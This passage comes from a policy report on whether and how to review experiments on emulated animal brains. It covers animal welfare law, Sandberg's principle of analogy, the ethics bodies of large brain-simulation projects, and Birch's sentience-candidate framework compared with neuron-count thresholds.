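European rules have a similar structure. EU Directive 2010/63 protects "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods", such as octopuses and squid. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and "any living cephalopod". Under the Act, an animal is alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. Mapping destroys the brain, so the Act's protection ends before the copy exists.

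The definition of "animal" in the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 omits the word "living" and adds crabs, lobsters and their relatives. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have considered how their policies affect animals, but it does not regulate experiments. Rost (2026) argues in *The Sentience Readiness Index* that this framework could in principle extend to non-biological beings. Parliament would have to amend the Act to do this, because ministers can add only invertebrates to the definition.

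| Law or policy | Laboratory mouse | Octopus | Fruit fly | Emulated mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Animal Welfare Act | No | No | No | No |
| US Public Health Service policy | Yes, if a covered agency funds or conducts the work | No | No | No |
| EU Directive 2010/63 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK 1986 Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK 2022 Act | Yes, in government policy | Yes, in government policy | No | No |

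Institutions can go further than these laws. Wayne State University's *Use of Invertebrate Animals in Research, Teaching, and Testing* notes that neither US definition includes invertebrates, but the university still provides guidance on them because it belongs to a voluntary accreditation scheme. A university could do the same for emulations without a change in the law.

### The animal behind the emulation

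A mouse emulation project would begin with ordinary animal research. The team would operate on living mice to record their brain activity, then kill them to map their brains. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) administers the Public Health Service (PHS) policy on research animals. According to its guidance, *PHS Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2006), research on dead tissue needs review if researchers kill the animal to get the tissue or manipulate the animal for the project beforehand. The mouse project would do both. The guidance also covers larval fish, including the young zebrafish that emulation researchers often record, because they have vertebrae.

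The committee must have at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist experienced in animal research, a person whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve the work, require changes or refuse, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal. Researchers must cause no more pain than sound research requires, and must justify in writing any decision to withhold pain relief from an animal that would need it. The committee fully reviews each project at least every three years and can suspend it. According to NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements*, a team without valid approval cannot charge its animal work to a grant.

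British rules are at least as demanding at this stage. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes separate licences for the project, each person working on it and the establishment, along with a cost-benefit assessment of every project. The team would need all of these to record from a mouse, but none of them to run the resulting model.

A privately funded American company that uses laboratory-bred mice could avoid even the first stage of review. The Animal Welfare Act excludes these mice, and the Public Health Service policy applies only to research funded by a covered agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Animal Use in Federal Biomedical Research*, agreements extend the policy to research funded by the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, but a company with only private investors would still be outside it. State law or voluntary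 accreditation might fill the gap. EU and British law apply regardless of who funds the research.

The committee's oversight also ends when the mouse dies. None of its approval criteria concern what a team will do with the brain map, although the team could make any number of emulations from one map.

### Why an emulation counts as a welfare gain

Animal research policy in most countries follows the "Three Rs" of replacing animals where possible, reducing the number used and refining experiments so they hurt less. Under the Public Health Service policy, researchers should consider "mathematical models, computer simulation, and in vitro biological systems". When Congress strengthened the Animal Welfare Act in 1985, it found that methods without animals were faster, cheaper and more accurate for some purposes.

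Governments have since pushed harder to replace laboratory animals. In April 2025 NIH announced that it would prioritize methods based on human biology, including computational models, and in November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science. An experiment on an emulated mouse adds nothing to the count of animals used, so it appears as a welfare gain however the mouse was treated. The team also saves money, satisfies the duty to look for replacements and needs no committee approval. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, calls a perfect emulation "the ideal lab animal".

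Replacement policy is right about almost every model in use today. A set of equations that predicts how the liver breaks down a drug cannot suffer, and using it instead of a painful animal test is a gain. The problem arises only as a model comes to resemble a whole nervous system, and the policy sets no threshold at which anyone has to check whether the model can suffer.

Emulation would not replace animals immediately. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports Sandberg's point that accurate virtual animals will probably require tests on real ones first. The number of animals used could rise for years before it fell.

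But if approval for an emulated experiment were harder to get than approval for the same experiment on living mice, some researchers would go back to living mice, which almost certainly do feel pain. A sensible rule would therefore never be stricter for emulated animals than for living ones.

### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg's principle, quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, is that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Under this principle, if it would be wrong to pinch a rat's tail for no good reason, it would be wrong to do it to an emulated rat until someone shows that the emulation cannot suffer from it.

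His main reason is that the question of whether software can suffer may stay open for a long time. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably not agree on the answer, and that there is no easy way to prove it. He also rejects the argument that software has never been known to suffer, because people have only ever been flesh and blood and might not recognise suffering in software if it existed.

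He thinks precaution could take little effort, too. A programmer can give an emulated animal a virtual painkiller better than any drug by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. He also argues that pinching an emulated mouse's tail expresses the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one's. That argument would hold even if the emulation felt nothing, but it applies to gratuitous cruelty, not to a scientist testing a painkiller.

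The US already has a similar rule. Under Public Health Service policy, researchers should assume, "unless the contrary is established", that procedures which cause pain in humans may cause pain in other animals. Sandberg in effect extends this presumption from other species to software. This is a large extension, because mice and humans share ancestors and nerve chemistry and both have living bodies, while an emulation shares only the organisation that its builders managed to copy.

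### Objections to the principle

One objection to requiring committee approval is cost. BioEdge describes emulation as attractive to scientists who want a low-cost way to do animal experiments, and much of that advantage would disappear if every run needed approval. The objection is weaker if committees review a whole programme of runs once, as they already do for experiments on hundreds of mice. A reader in an online discussion of Sandberg's draft, *Ethics of brain emulation*, raised a different objection, that it is perverse to worry about research animals at all while farms raise billions of animals in poor conditions. Those conditions are a good reason to do more for farm animals, but they don't make emulated pain acceptable.

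A deeper objection is that software may be unable to feel. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness might depend on the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model that copied only the firing of neurons would not be conscious, however well it predicted the animal's behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain would be conscious too. Sandberg's principle applies if there is a reasonable chance that Chalmers is right. Someone who is nearly certain that he is wrong has little reason to accept the burden it imposes.

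Another reader of the draft could not take seriously a paper about software suffering that never defined suffering. Sandberg had acknowledged in it that nobody yet understands what suffering is. Animal care committees also work without a definition, because they can rely on the animal's behaviour and its similarity to humans. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a program built to imitate an animal.

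Faulty copies are the hardest case, because the principle depends on a "corresponding animal". Sandberg suggested that if the electrical activity in an emulation looked nothing like the real animal's, it would count as evidence against consciousness. He would conclude the same from the equivalent of an epileptic seizure, but with more unease. However, activity unlike a mouse's shows only that the program is a poor copy of a mouse, not that it feels nothing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, by contrast, argued that the first conscious machines would suffer from their deficits, and that no ethics committee would include anyone to represent them.

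A committee would normally give a sick or damaged mouse more care than a healthy one. For emulations, it could require a team to show that a defect removes the capacity to suffer before using that defect to justify less protection. This rule would also cover many programs that feel nothing, so it would make sense only for models that reproduce most of a brain.

### Would extending the law work?

Chomanski doubts that extending the existing statutes to emulations would work. The Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, so lawmakers might exclude their emulations too, and some scholars say that officials underenforce the protections it does offer. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. Some scholars in that literature, however, complain that nobody has workable criteria for measuring a board's success, and a lack of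 criteria doesn't show that boards fail.

He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep some of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but he concedes it would also give them a financial interest in abuse occurring. Outsiders would also need access to a company's private servers to find it, whereas a committee can demand records before the work begins.

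### A painful experiment on an emulated mouse

Suppose a team wants to test a drug for chronic nerve pain on an emulated mouse with a simulated body. In living mice, researchers damage a nerve in the hind leg, wait until the paw becomes abnormally sensitive, give the drug and record how readily the animal pulls the paw away from a touch. The team does the same in software over 14 simulated days.

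Under the EU directive, a regulator would first classify the experiment's severity as "non-recovery", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". In a non-recovery experiment, the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes. Moderate pain that lasts a long time counts as severe. The nerve experiment would probably be moderate or severe in a living mouse. With narrow exceptions, the directive prohibits severe pain that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved.

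Sandberg's principle would let a committee give the emulation the same class. This is a reasonable starting point, but it could be wrong. The experiment might hurt the emulation more than it would hurt a mouse if the emulation lacked the chemistry that dampens pain, and it would probably not hurt at all if the emulation lacked working pain circuits.

Reviewers then carry out a harm-benefit analysis, deciding whether the expected results justify the animals' suffering. Suppose the living experiment needs 200 mice, while the team plans 10,000 emulation runs of 14 days each so that it can repeat the experiment under 50 different settings of quantities that nobody has measured. If an emulation that felt pain would feel it as a mouse does, replacing the living mice would reduce expected suffering when the chance that the emulation feels anything is below 2 per cent (200 divided by 10,000), and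 increase it when the chance is higher.

Nobody can estimate the chance so precisely. Rost cites a survey in which 67 specialists gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle, but the chance that a particular mouse model feels pain could be far lower. The calculation is still useful because halving the number of runs halves the expected harm, whatever the true probability.

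The benefit depends on how faithful the model is. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, lists among his questions whether emulations would be accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools. A team that leaves out the pain signals avoids most of the ethical problem but can't use the model to test a painkiller. A team that keeps them has to claim both that the model reproduces pain well enough to predict a drug's effects and that it does not feel pain. Both claims could be true if feeling depends on living tissue, but a committee should ask the team to defend them together.

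A committee could settle many of the practical questions. It could ask whether the study needs simulated pain at all, whether fewer or shorter runs would be enough, and at what point the team will halt a run. It could check the model's activity against recordings from living mice, though it would need advice from a computational neuroscientist. The Public Health Service policy allows committees to consult such outside experts, who may not vote. The committee could also forbid the team to save a copy in the middle of a painful run, because anyone who restarted that copy would restart the pain.

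An animal care committee could not determine whether an emulation feels anything, or how badly a defective copy suffers compared with a living mouse. Its veterinarian would look for guarding, loss of appetite or changes in facial expression, which a simulated body might not have. The committee also could not determine whether running an identical program twice causes twice the suffering or only repeats the same calculation. Sandberg expects relevant evidence on software suffering only when someone can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain, and by then teams may have been experimenting on emulated mice for decades.

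## How did the large brain projects govern their own ethics?

Animal care committees have no authority over simulated brains, but some of the largest projects that built them had their own ethics advisers. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, had an ethics programme whose staff included philosophers, social scientists and lawyers. In the United States, NIH's BRAIN Initiative has a standing group of neuroethics advisers. The Swiss Blue Brain Project, which tried to rebuild a rodent brain in software between 2005 and 2024, seems to have had nothing comparable.

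These bodies could advise scientists, and the Human Brain Project's compliance staff could also demand paperwork. None appears to have had the power to stop a simulation, and none is documented as having delayed or ended one.

| Programme | Who could advise | Who could require something | Who could stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | An outside advisory board, an in-house ethics team and an "ethics rapporteur" in each scientific group | Compliance staff, who checked each team's approvals | Local ethics committees, and the European Commission as funder |
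| Blue Brain | Nobody on public record | Nobody on public record | In principle, its host university and the Swiss government as funder |
| BRAIN Initiative | The Neuroethics Working Group | NIH, through conditions on grants | Local ethics committees, and NIH as funder |

Local committees could halt experiments on animals or patients, but that power did not extend to what a team later ran on a computer.

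### Inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project received €607 million from the EU and involved more than 500 scientists at 155 institutions, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), an expert panel's report for the European Commission. The project's original proposal aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

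Neuroscientists and philosophers agreed at a planning meeting in Paris in 2011 that the project should include research on ethics, as its leaders recall in *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023), a collection of closing essays. About 5 per cent of the budget went to the social sciences and humanities, or roughly €30 million if that share applied to all the EU money. A Foresight Lab at King's College London worked out possible consequences of the research, sometimes by writing short science fiction. Other staff consulted the public or checked that more than 100 research tasks had the approvals they needed. Each scientific group also had a rapporteur, usually one of its own researchers, who kept a one-page list of its ethical issues, updated it every year and discussed it with the ethics director and outside advisers.

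In 2014 the project appointed two committees of outside advisers, with 15 members between them and a mandate so vague that they spent their first months working out what they were supposed to do. One was to handle research ethics, but local committees already carried out the legally required reviews. The project merged its two committees in 2015 into a nine-member Ethics Advisory Board. Three former members wrote in Bitsch's collection that volunteers could not keep up with everything sensitive in such a large project. The board eventually limited itself to the higher-level issues that the project's coordinators and team leaders submitted. This weakened the safeguard, because a leader who saw no problem would submit nothing, although the board could also learn of problems in its yearly discussions with the rapporteurs.

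The former members counted an ombudsperson and a system for registering concerns among their successes. They found no good way to counter optimism within the project about its prospects, or the pressure that comes with being "too big to fail". They recommended that future projects define an ethics committee's task before appointing its members, and consider paying those members.

Even simple requirements were hard to enforce. The project told members of its main governing bodies to declare their interests about once a year. *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (Guerrero, 2023), which compiles the rapporteurs' lists, reports that three members of one board never did so, despite repeated requests.

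### The opinion on dual use

The ethics team also published formal opinions on data protection, dual use and artificial intelligence. EU funding rules already barred the project from military work, but the team thought this too narrow. In its December 2018 opinion on dual use, the team extended the term to political, security and intelligence purposes, and recommended stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses. It also concluded that open science makes the applications of brain research difficult to manage responsibly, according to Research Professional News.

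The project's directors responded by setting up a dual-use working group with members from across the project, which met every two months. This is the clearest case of an opinion leading to a new structure, but the group had limited practical effect. For example, the project had released its Neurorobotics Platform, software that connects brain models to robot bodies, under an open-source licence that does not allow restrictions on military use. The rapporteurs noted the problem, and the team responsible added a disclaimer to its website and suggested a change of policy, but it could do little else because the project had already chosen the licence.

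The opinions also caused friction with some scientists, who questioned whether the ethics team had any mandate to make recommendations to the project, according to *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021), an account by members of the team.

### What the project concluded about simulated minds

The project's philosophers began studying simulation early. In 2014 Kathinka Evers, who led that work, and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai published a paper on what it means to simulate a brain. They warned that knowledge of the brain was still very limited and asked whether scientists would understand what they had built. A summary in Medical Xpress (2014) also raises the question of whether a successful simulation would amount to artificial consciousness.

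The project never developed a procedure for addressing that question. None of the three opinions was about simulated sentience, and Stahl and colleagues put the impact of creating artificial consciousness at the "highly speculative" end of the issues they dealt with. Guerrero's 2023 overview, from the project's final year, includes an entry from the group that studied the brain networks behind consciousness. The entry describes artificial sentience as ethically relevant but not directly related to the group's current work, and adds that people were still discussing whether to assess it more specifically.

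The low priority was reasonable for most of what the project built. One of its last demonstrations simulated whole brains in waking and anaesthetised states and compared mice, monkeys and humans. Such models usually treat large populations of neurons as single units, so they are far from emulations. The Neurorobotics Platform is a harder case because it gave brain models a body and could place them in a closed loop. The rapporteurs' entry for it covers data security and military misuse but not what a connected model might eventually feel. Its models were probably much too simple to feel anything, but the platform was open, so anyone could later connect a better one.

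Timing was a problem throughout. Researchers in one group thought that much of their work was too fundamental to raise clear ethical issues, and that speculating about distant uses was unhelpful. Their rapporteur asked how to begin early enough to be useful, but not so early that nobody could say anything meaningful.

The ethics director, Bernd Stahl, came to regret the team's early decision not to list the specific issues it expected. Members called this the "laundry list" and dropped the idea because the list might never end. In his essay for Bitsch's collection, Stahl argues that the list would have been worthwhile because ethical issues usually change slowly and past ones are a good guide. But he also says that the team had not foreseen the ethics of AI, which became one of its main topics. A list of triggers for emulation would presumably have similar gaps, so somebody would have to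 keep revising it.

### Blue Brain and the question of switching it off

Blue Brain's leaders made bolder claims about their models. In Lehrer's 2008 profile, *Out of the Blue*, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who directed the project at the Swiss university EPFL, called its model the only one that was "totally biologically accurate". The Swiss government had given the project about 20 million Swiss francs a year since 2011, according to Technology Networks. Schons notes that the project's published models covered only parts of a rat's brain, and that the largest had about 4.2 million neurons.

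There is no obvious public record of any institution reviewing the moral status of these simulations, though the university or the funder may have considered it privately. At a conference that The McGill Daily reported on, the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked Markram whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. Markram replied that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the Human Brain Project, which he also helped to lead in its early years.

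Markram referred the question to a team that could only advise, and that later classed artificial consciousness as highly speculative. Blue Brain was also a separate national project, so the European team probably had no say over it. A few million simulated neurons from a rat's cortex, without a body, probably felt nothing. But if Markram's description of their accuracy had been right, there would have been a good case for asking someone outside the project to check.

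### The BRAIN Initiative's working group

The BRAIN Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group advises NIH, which decides what to fund. In its guiding principles, published in 2018, the group asked researchers to put safety first, protect the privacy of brain data and watch for malign uses of their tools. A 2019 neuroethics "roadmap", written for the NIH director's advisers, called for closer integration of ethics into the research. Both documents are guidance, and neither sets a point at which a simulation needs permission.

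The group examined brain foundation models in 2024. These are large neural networks that learn general patterns from many kinds of brain recording and can then help with particular tasks, such as detecting a disease. In 2025 the group examined digital brain twins, which are computer models of an individual's brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) summarises a virtual meeting on 29 January 2026 that returned to foundation models. One example at the meeting, BrainLM, was trained on about 6,700 hours of brain scans and predicts traits such as age and anxiety.

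The members discussed privacy, consent and bias. One hard question was what should happen when people withdraw consent after a model has learned from their data. They also discussed the risk that users could reconstruct the original recordings from a finished model. They agreed that strong rules for handling data were essential, and considered appointing a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in the donors' interests.

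According to the summary, nobody raised the possibility that a model might have interests of its own. Focusing on data and misuse is sensible for foundation models, which predict recordings without copying any brain's wiring. Digital twins could come closer to emulation as they improve, but the ethical issues the summary lists from the group's earlier events, including the one on twins, are also mainly about data and misuse. The group was still active in January 2026, when it welcomed a new co-chair, Amy McGuire, and planned to meet again in August.

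### Does embedded ethics work better than outside review?

The Human Brain Project is the largest test so far of embedded ethics, in which ethicists work alongside scientists. Stahl and colleagues believe it is the largest investment of its kind in any single project. The organoid intelligence programme later adopted the same approach on a smaller scale. Supporters argue that ordinary research ethics encourages scientists to consider ethical questions settled once a form is signed, while embedded ethicists can keep the discussion open.

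Some of the evidence is favourable. The ethics team's work on dual use led to a new working group, which scientists on the governing bodies proposed. Women's share of scientific leadership positions rose from 16 per cent in September 2017 to 36 per cent in January 2022, after the project hired equality specialists and its leaders committed to a reference figure for each career level. The project also reorganised during those years, so these measures may not account for the whole rise. Still, this is the best-measured change in the record, and it came in an area where the goal was a number that anyone could check.

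Stahl and colleagues concede that the wider programme's success is "difficult to prove". They could count papers, workshops and approvals, but struggled to show that research had changed. Legal compliance tended to crowd out other questions, some scientists saw ethics as a distraction, and others did not know they could ask the ethics team for help. Former members of the Foresight Lab wrote that such work needs real influence over a project's priorities and a role that the project's leaders accept.

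Outside pressure, by contrast, forced some large changes. In July 2014, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the Human Brain Project's governance and science. After mediation, the project changed both, and its board took over the duties of its three executive directors, including Markram. The dispute was not about simulated minds, but it shows that critics can change a project's direction quickly when it needs their support. The Commission's ethics reviewers also rejected the project's early attempts at compliance as unsatisfactory. The project kept revising its system until it received the top rating, "excellent", for the first time in May 2022. The team also mapped the ethical issues the project raised, partly because the reviewers kept asking what they were.

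The record does not support the claim that embedded ethics works better than outside review, because the Human Brain Project had both and nobody ran a similar project with only one. Embedded staff were better placed to find problems, since they met the scientists and saw plans early. Outsiders could use money or reputation as leverage. An emulation project could use embedded rapporteurs to prepare evidence for an outside reviewer, though the rapporteurs would need protection if their findings embarrassed their colleagues.

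### Has an ethics body ever stopped a simulation?

In the three programmes, the closest thing to a documented intervention by an ethics team expanded brain simulation work rather than restricting it. In 2015 the Foresight Lab held a workshop on how groups that build brain models could work together. The workshop began a conversation with The Virtual Brain, a platform for simulating whole brains that was then outside the Human Brain Project. The platform later joined the project and became one of its main components. The lab called this the main long-term impact of its work on collaboration, and an unexpected one.

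The lack of a refusal does not show that the ethics bodies failed. The simulations covered fragments of brains or were very coarse, so a well-informed reviewer would probably have approved them all. Embedded ethicists may also have changed plans in conversations that nobody wrote down.

There is no evidence in the record that these arrangements would work if a simulation raised a serious welfare concern. The Ethics Advisory Board relied on the project's own leaders and rapporteurs to report problems, and its role was to advise. A board with the power to refuse and its own access to project plans might have behaved quite differently, but none of the three programmes seems to have tried one.

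## Should a gate be a simple countable line or a judgment about sentience?

The large brain projects had ethics advisers but no trigger that obliged anyone to review a simulation, and the experts who proposed triggers for organoids left the thresholds undefined. The two main kinds of trigger are bright lines and principled thresholds. A bright line is a fact anyone can check by counting or looking, such as the number of neurons. A principled threshold refers directly to what matters, such as a realistic chance that the system can suffer.

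### The case for counting

An inspector with no training in neuroscience can enforce a numerical limit by checking a model's neuron count against it, as an embryo inspector checks dates against a time limit. Researchers also know before they apply for funding whether the rule covers them. A number is harder to dispute than a judgment about sentience, because a team that wants to avoid such a judgment can usually find an expert who thinks its model feels nothing.

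Firm numbers also reassure the public, though perhaps not for long. BioEdge's 2016 article *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos* quotes the bioethicist Insoo Hyun describing the 14-day embryo limit as "a public-policy tool" and not a strict moral distinction. In the same article, the stem cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge promises that a 28-day limit would be "an inflexible barrier". Ten years later he welcomed a recommendation of 30 days. He broke no promise, since Britain never adopted 28 days, but the episode suggests that a number reassures people only until there is a good reason to change it. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, worries that a series of such changes, each too small to provoke opposition, could take a society somewhere it would have refused to go in one step.

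A bright line can be somewhat arbitrary and still work if the number is closely related to the danger. Nothing special happens at the legal alcohol limit for drivers, for example, but alcohol reliably makes driving more dangerous. Birch points out that governments understand driving well enough to set such limits, but do not understand sentience nearly as well.

### What a neuron count gets wrong

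The link between neuron count and feeling is weak. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) gives the example of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It has about 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cortex, yet there is no evidence that it generates conscious experience. People born without one have problems with movement but can otherwise develop normally. An emulation of a human cerebellum alone would have 69,000 times as many neurons as a one-million-neuron limit allows, but would probably feel nothing.

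A count can also miss harmful work, because a small system with the right organisation might suffer. It also gives teams a reason to design just under the line. The builders of a mouse model could let each simulated unit stand for 100 neurons, which would turn 70 million neurons into 700,000 units. The count would not show whether the model was now too crude to feel anything or reproduced the same processes more efficiently.

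### The case for a threshold based on sentience

A threshold based on sentience avoids these mistakes in principle, and can be more permissive than a count. Britain's Warnock committee noted that people who cared mainly about an embryo's capacity to feel might set the research limit at 22 or 23 days, when the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord starts to close, minus a few days for safety. Birch argues that the evidence supports concern about sentience only from about 12 weeks. If feeling were the only concern, the 14-day limit would therefore forbid many weeks of harmless research. Birch doesn't propose such a late limit, though, because many people object to embryo research for other reasons.

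The main objection to a gate based on sentience is that there is no agreed test for it. As those two estimates show, people who agreed that sentience was what mattered could still place the limit at three weeks or at twelve.

Without a test for sentience, the judgment depends on which theory the reviewers favour, and sometimes on how they apply it. Rost describes two analyses that applied global workspace theory to AI systems. One concluded that some current systems may already meet the theory's conditions, while the other found no strong candidates. A reviewer who thinks consciousness requires life would exempt software altogether. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, although he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain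 or a living thing.

Reviewers could look instead for markers, which are observable signs that usually accompany feeling. But a designer can reproduce a marker without the feeling it normally indicates. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot only converts pressure into a programmed expression. Birch calls this the gaming problem. It is worst for language models, which learn from human writing how people describe their feelings.

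Regulators who start with a judgment about sentience often end up counting anyway. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) describes how the eight criteria Birch's team developed for animals work as a score. An animal that meets at least five is supposed to qualify for protection under welfare law. Researchers usually collect evidence from a few species, and policymakers then apply the findings to a whole class of animals, partly because this makes legislation simpler. The resulting list of protected animals is easy to check, even though writing it required a judgment about sentience.

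### Birch's framework

Because there is no test for sentience, Birch would have reviewers ask whether a system is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. A candidate must have a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and there must be enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short but might qualify after more research is an "investigation priority". Birch counts all adult vertebrates, octopuses and adult insects as candidates, and spiders and nematode worms, including the much-studied *C. elegans*, as investigation priorities.

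Birch decides what is realistic by looking at the range of serious scientific opinion. At one end is the view that sentience requires brain structures found only in primates. At the other is the view that the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can be enough, as can structures that do a similar job in other animals, such as part of the insect brain. Birch thinks scientists who disagree about which view is correct should still be able to agree that every view in this range deserves attention, and to set aside views outside it, such as the idea that a spinal cord can feel on its own. A system can then be a candidate because one credible theory implies that it may be sentient, even if other theories imply the opposite.

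Being a candidate does not settle how people should treat a system. It obliges them to consider precautions in proportion to the risk, and Birch would give that decision to a citizens' panel advised by experts. The panel would apply four tests to each proposed precaution:

- Is it permissible in principle?
- Would it reduce the risk enough?
- Is it reasonably necessary, or would something less harmful be adequate?
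- Is it consistent with how society handles similar risks?

For artificial systems, Birch adds a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should go further than today's technology requires, to allow for where the technology could credibly go next. He suggests licensing any company whose work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial experience or knowingly risks creating it. Birch thinks the ban deserves discussion but leans towards licensing, because a ban would also mean losing benefits such as replacing animal experiments.

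### How it treats organoids and emulations

For organoids, Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" based on how doctors define death. Doctors may take organs from a donor whose brainstem has permanently stopped working, however much of the cortex survives, because every serious theory implies that such a person cannot be conscious. By the same reasoning, an organoid made only of cortical tissue is not a sentience candidate, whatever its size. An organoid of any size would be a candidate if it had sleep-wake cycles and a working brainstem, a connection to one, or an artificial substitute. Birch leaves room for other routes to candidacy, so an organoid without a brainstem is not automatically ruled out.

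Birch's test for emulations depends on behaviour. Suppose a team builds a complete neuron-by-neuron copy of an insect, fish or mouse and lets it explore a real or virtual environment. If the copy shows the behaviour that made the animal a candidate for sentience, Birch thinks the copy must be a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too fine to affect behaviour, but thinks we should not risk ruling out the copy on that basis.

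Birch also holds that the gaming problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals, which is right if the behaviour comes from the copied wiring. But in Eon's 2026 fly, controllers trained to imitate real flies produced the walking, so its gait was no better evidence than the robot's grimace. Reviewers would have to find out which parts of the model produced a behaviour before relying on it as evidence.

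### What critics say

*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) summarises the book for the journal *Animal Sentience*, which has since published about 20 commentaries, several of them relevant to emulation.

In *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience* (2026), Hansen and Christoffer Olesen point out that scientists identified the markers of sentience in living things, where some of them help the organism keep itself alive. The same markers may be less reliable in an artificial system that does not maintain itself. This is a reasonable doubt about Birch's test for emulations. The theories in his range are about which parts of a brain are needed for sentience, so agreement on that range does not settle whether a software copy of those parts would feel anything. The doubt weakens the evidence from an emulated mouse, but there is still a realistic possibility that the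 mouse can suffer, which is all that candidacy requires.

Tomasz Zuradzki argues in *The varieties of precaution* (2026) that giving priority to the risk of overlooking sentience needs a better justification, tailored to each kind of case. Overprotecting emulations could also do harm by sending researchers back to living mice.

Other critics question the procedure. *Sentience and society*, a commentary in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that the framework takes too little account of the values already present in the experts' science. Birch accepts that calling something a candidate involves a value judgment, so the work can't be divided cleanly between experts who assess evidence and citizens who weigh values. John Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), fears that seeking agreement among people with very different moral views will produce a minimal standard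 of protection. The risk is especially high for emulations, because many people will think that software deserves no protection.

### Four systems and two rules

The practical differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose one rule requires review of any system with at least one million neurons, and another requires review of any system run in a closed loop. A regulator applies both to four projects:

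- a fly brain model of about 140,000 neurons in a virtual body, like those of 2026
- a faithful emulation of a bee, with slightly under one million neurons, in a virtual body
- an organoid of two million neurons, alone in a dish and without a brainstem
- an emulation of a whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, that has no body yet and receives only recorded sights and sounds

| System | One-million-neuron line | Closed-loop rule | Birch's approach |
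|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model | Misses it | Catches it | Probably not a candidate, because it reproduces little of a fly's behaviour |
| Bee emulation | Misses it | Catches it | Candidate |
| Organoid | Catches it | Misses it | Not a candidate under the brainstem rule |
| Mouse emulation | Catches it | Misses it until it has a body | Probably a candidate if its midbrain works and it has sleep-wake cycles |

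If Birch's approach is right, each rule gets two of the four cases wrong. Under the neuron line, a harmless organoid goes to review and the bee does not. Bees have roughly one million neurons, so even a careful count might not settle which side of the line the bee falls on. Because a copy with 90 per cent of the neurons can count as a whole brain, a team copying a bee with 1.1 million neurons could include 990,000, call the result complete and stay under the line.

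The closed-loop rule covers the bee, but it also covers a fly model that probably feels nothing and would cover any game-playing fly model a hobbyist runs. It misses the bodiless mouse, which may be the most worrying of the four cases. A system does not need a body to be in pain. Birch notes that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost, so the brain's pain mechanisms can operate without the usual signal from the body.

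Combining the rules does not solve the problem. Requiring a project to meet both conditions would send none of the four to review, while accepting either one would send all four, including the two that probably don't need it.

### A line that starts an inquiry

An either-or gate is much more attractive if crossing the line only starts an expert inquiry rather than deciding the outcome. A false alarm then leads to a short review instead of a cancelled project, so regulators can set the line low enough to include emulations of a bee and of a mouse without a body.

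The experts could also decide whether the mouse was a candidate for sentience, and which precautions were proportionate if it was, without having to establish that it was sentient. For the organoid, they would check for a working brainstem or any other reason for concern. For the fly, they would check how much of its behaviour came from the copied wiring. Many hobbyists use the same public fly model, so one inquiry could cover all of them until someone changed the model substantially.

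The reviewers' workload depends on how quickly they can dismiss the easy cases. Suppose 300 projects a year cross the line, a first check takes one hour and a full review takes 40. Giving every project a full review would take 12,000 hours. If every project got a first check and only one in 20 needed a full review, the total would be 900 hours. The workload matters because participants at the Asilomar conference on organoids named being "too bureaucratic, onerous, or too broad" as a way for oversight to fail, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute.

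A citizens' panel could not meet for every project. In his discussion of pain relief for fetuses, Birch says the public should help set general norms and leaves decisions about particular patients to doctors. Emulation review could work the same way, with a panel deciding what a bee or mouse emulation is owed and reviewers applying that decision to each project.

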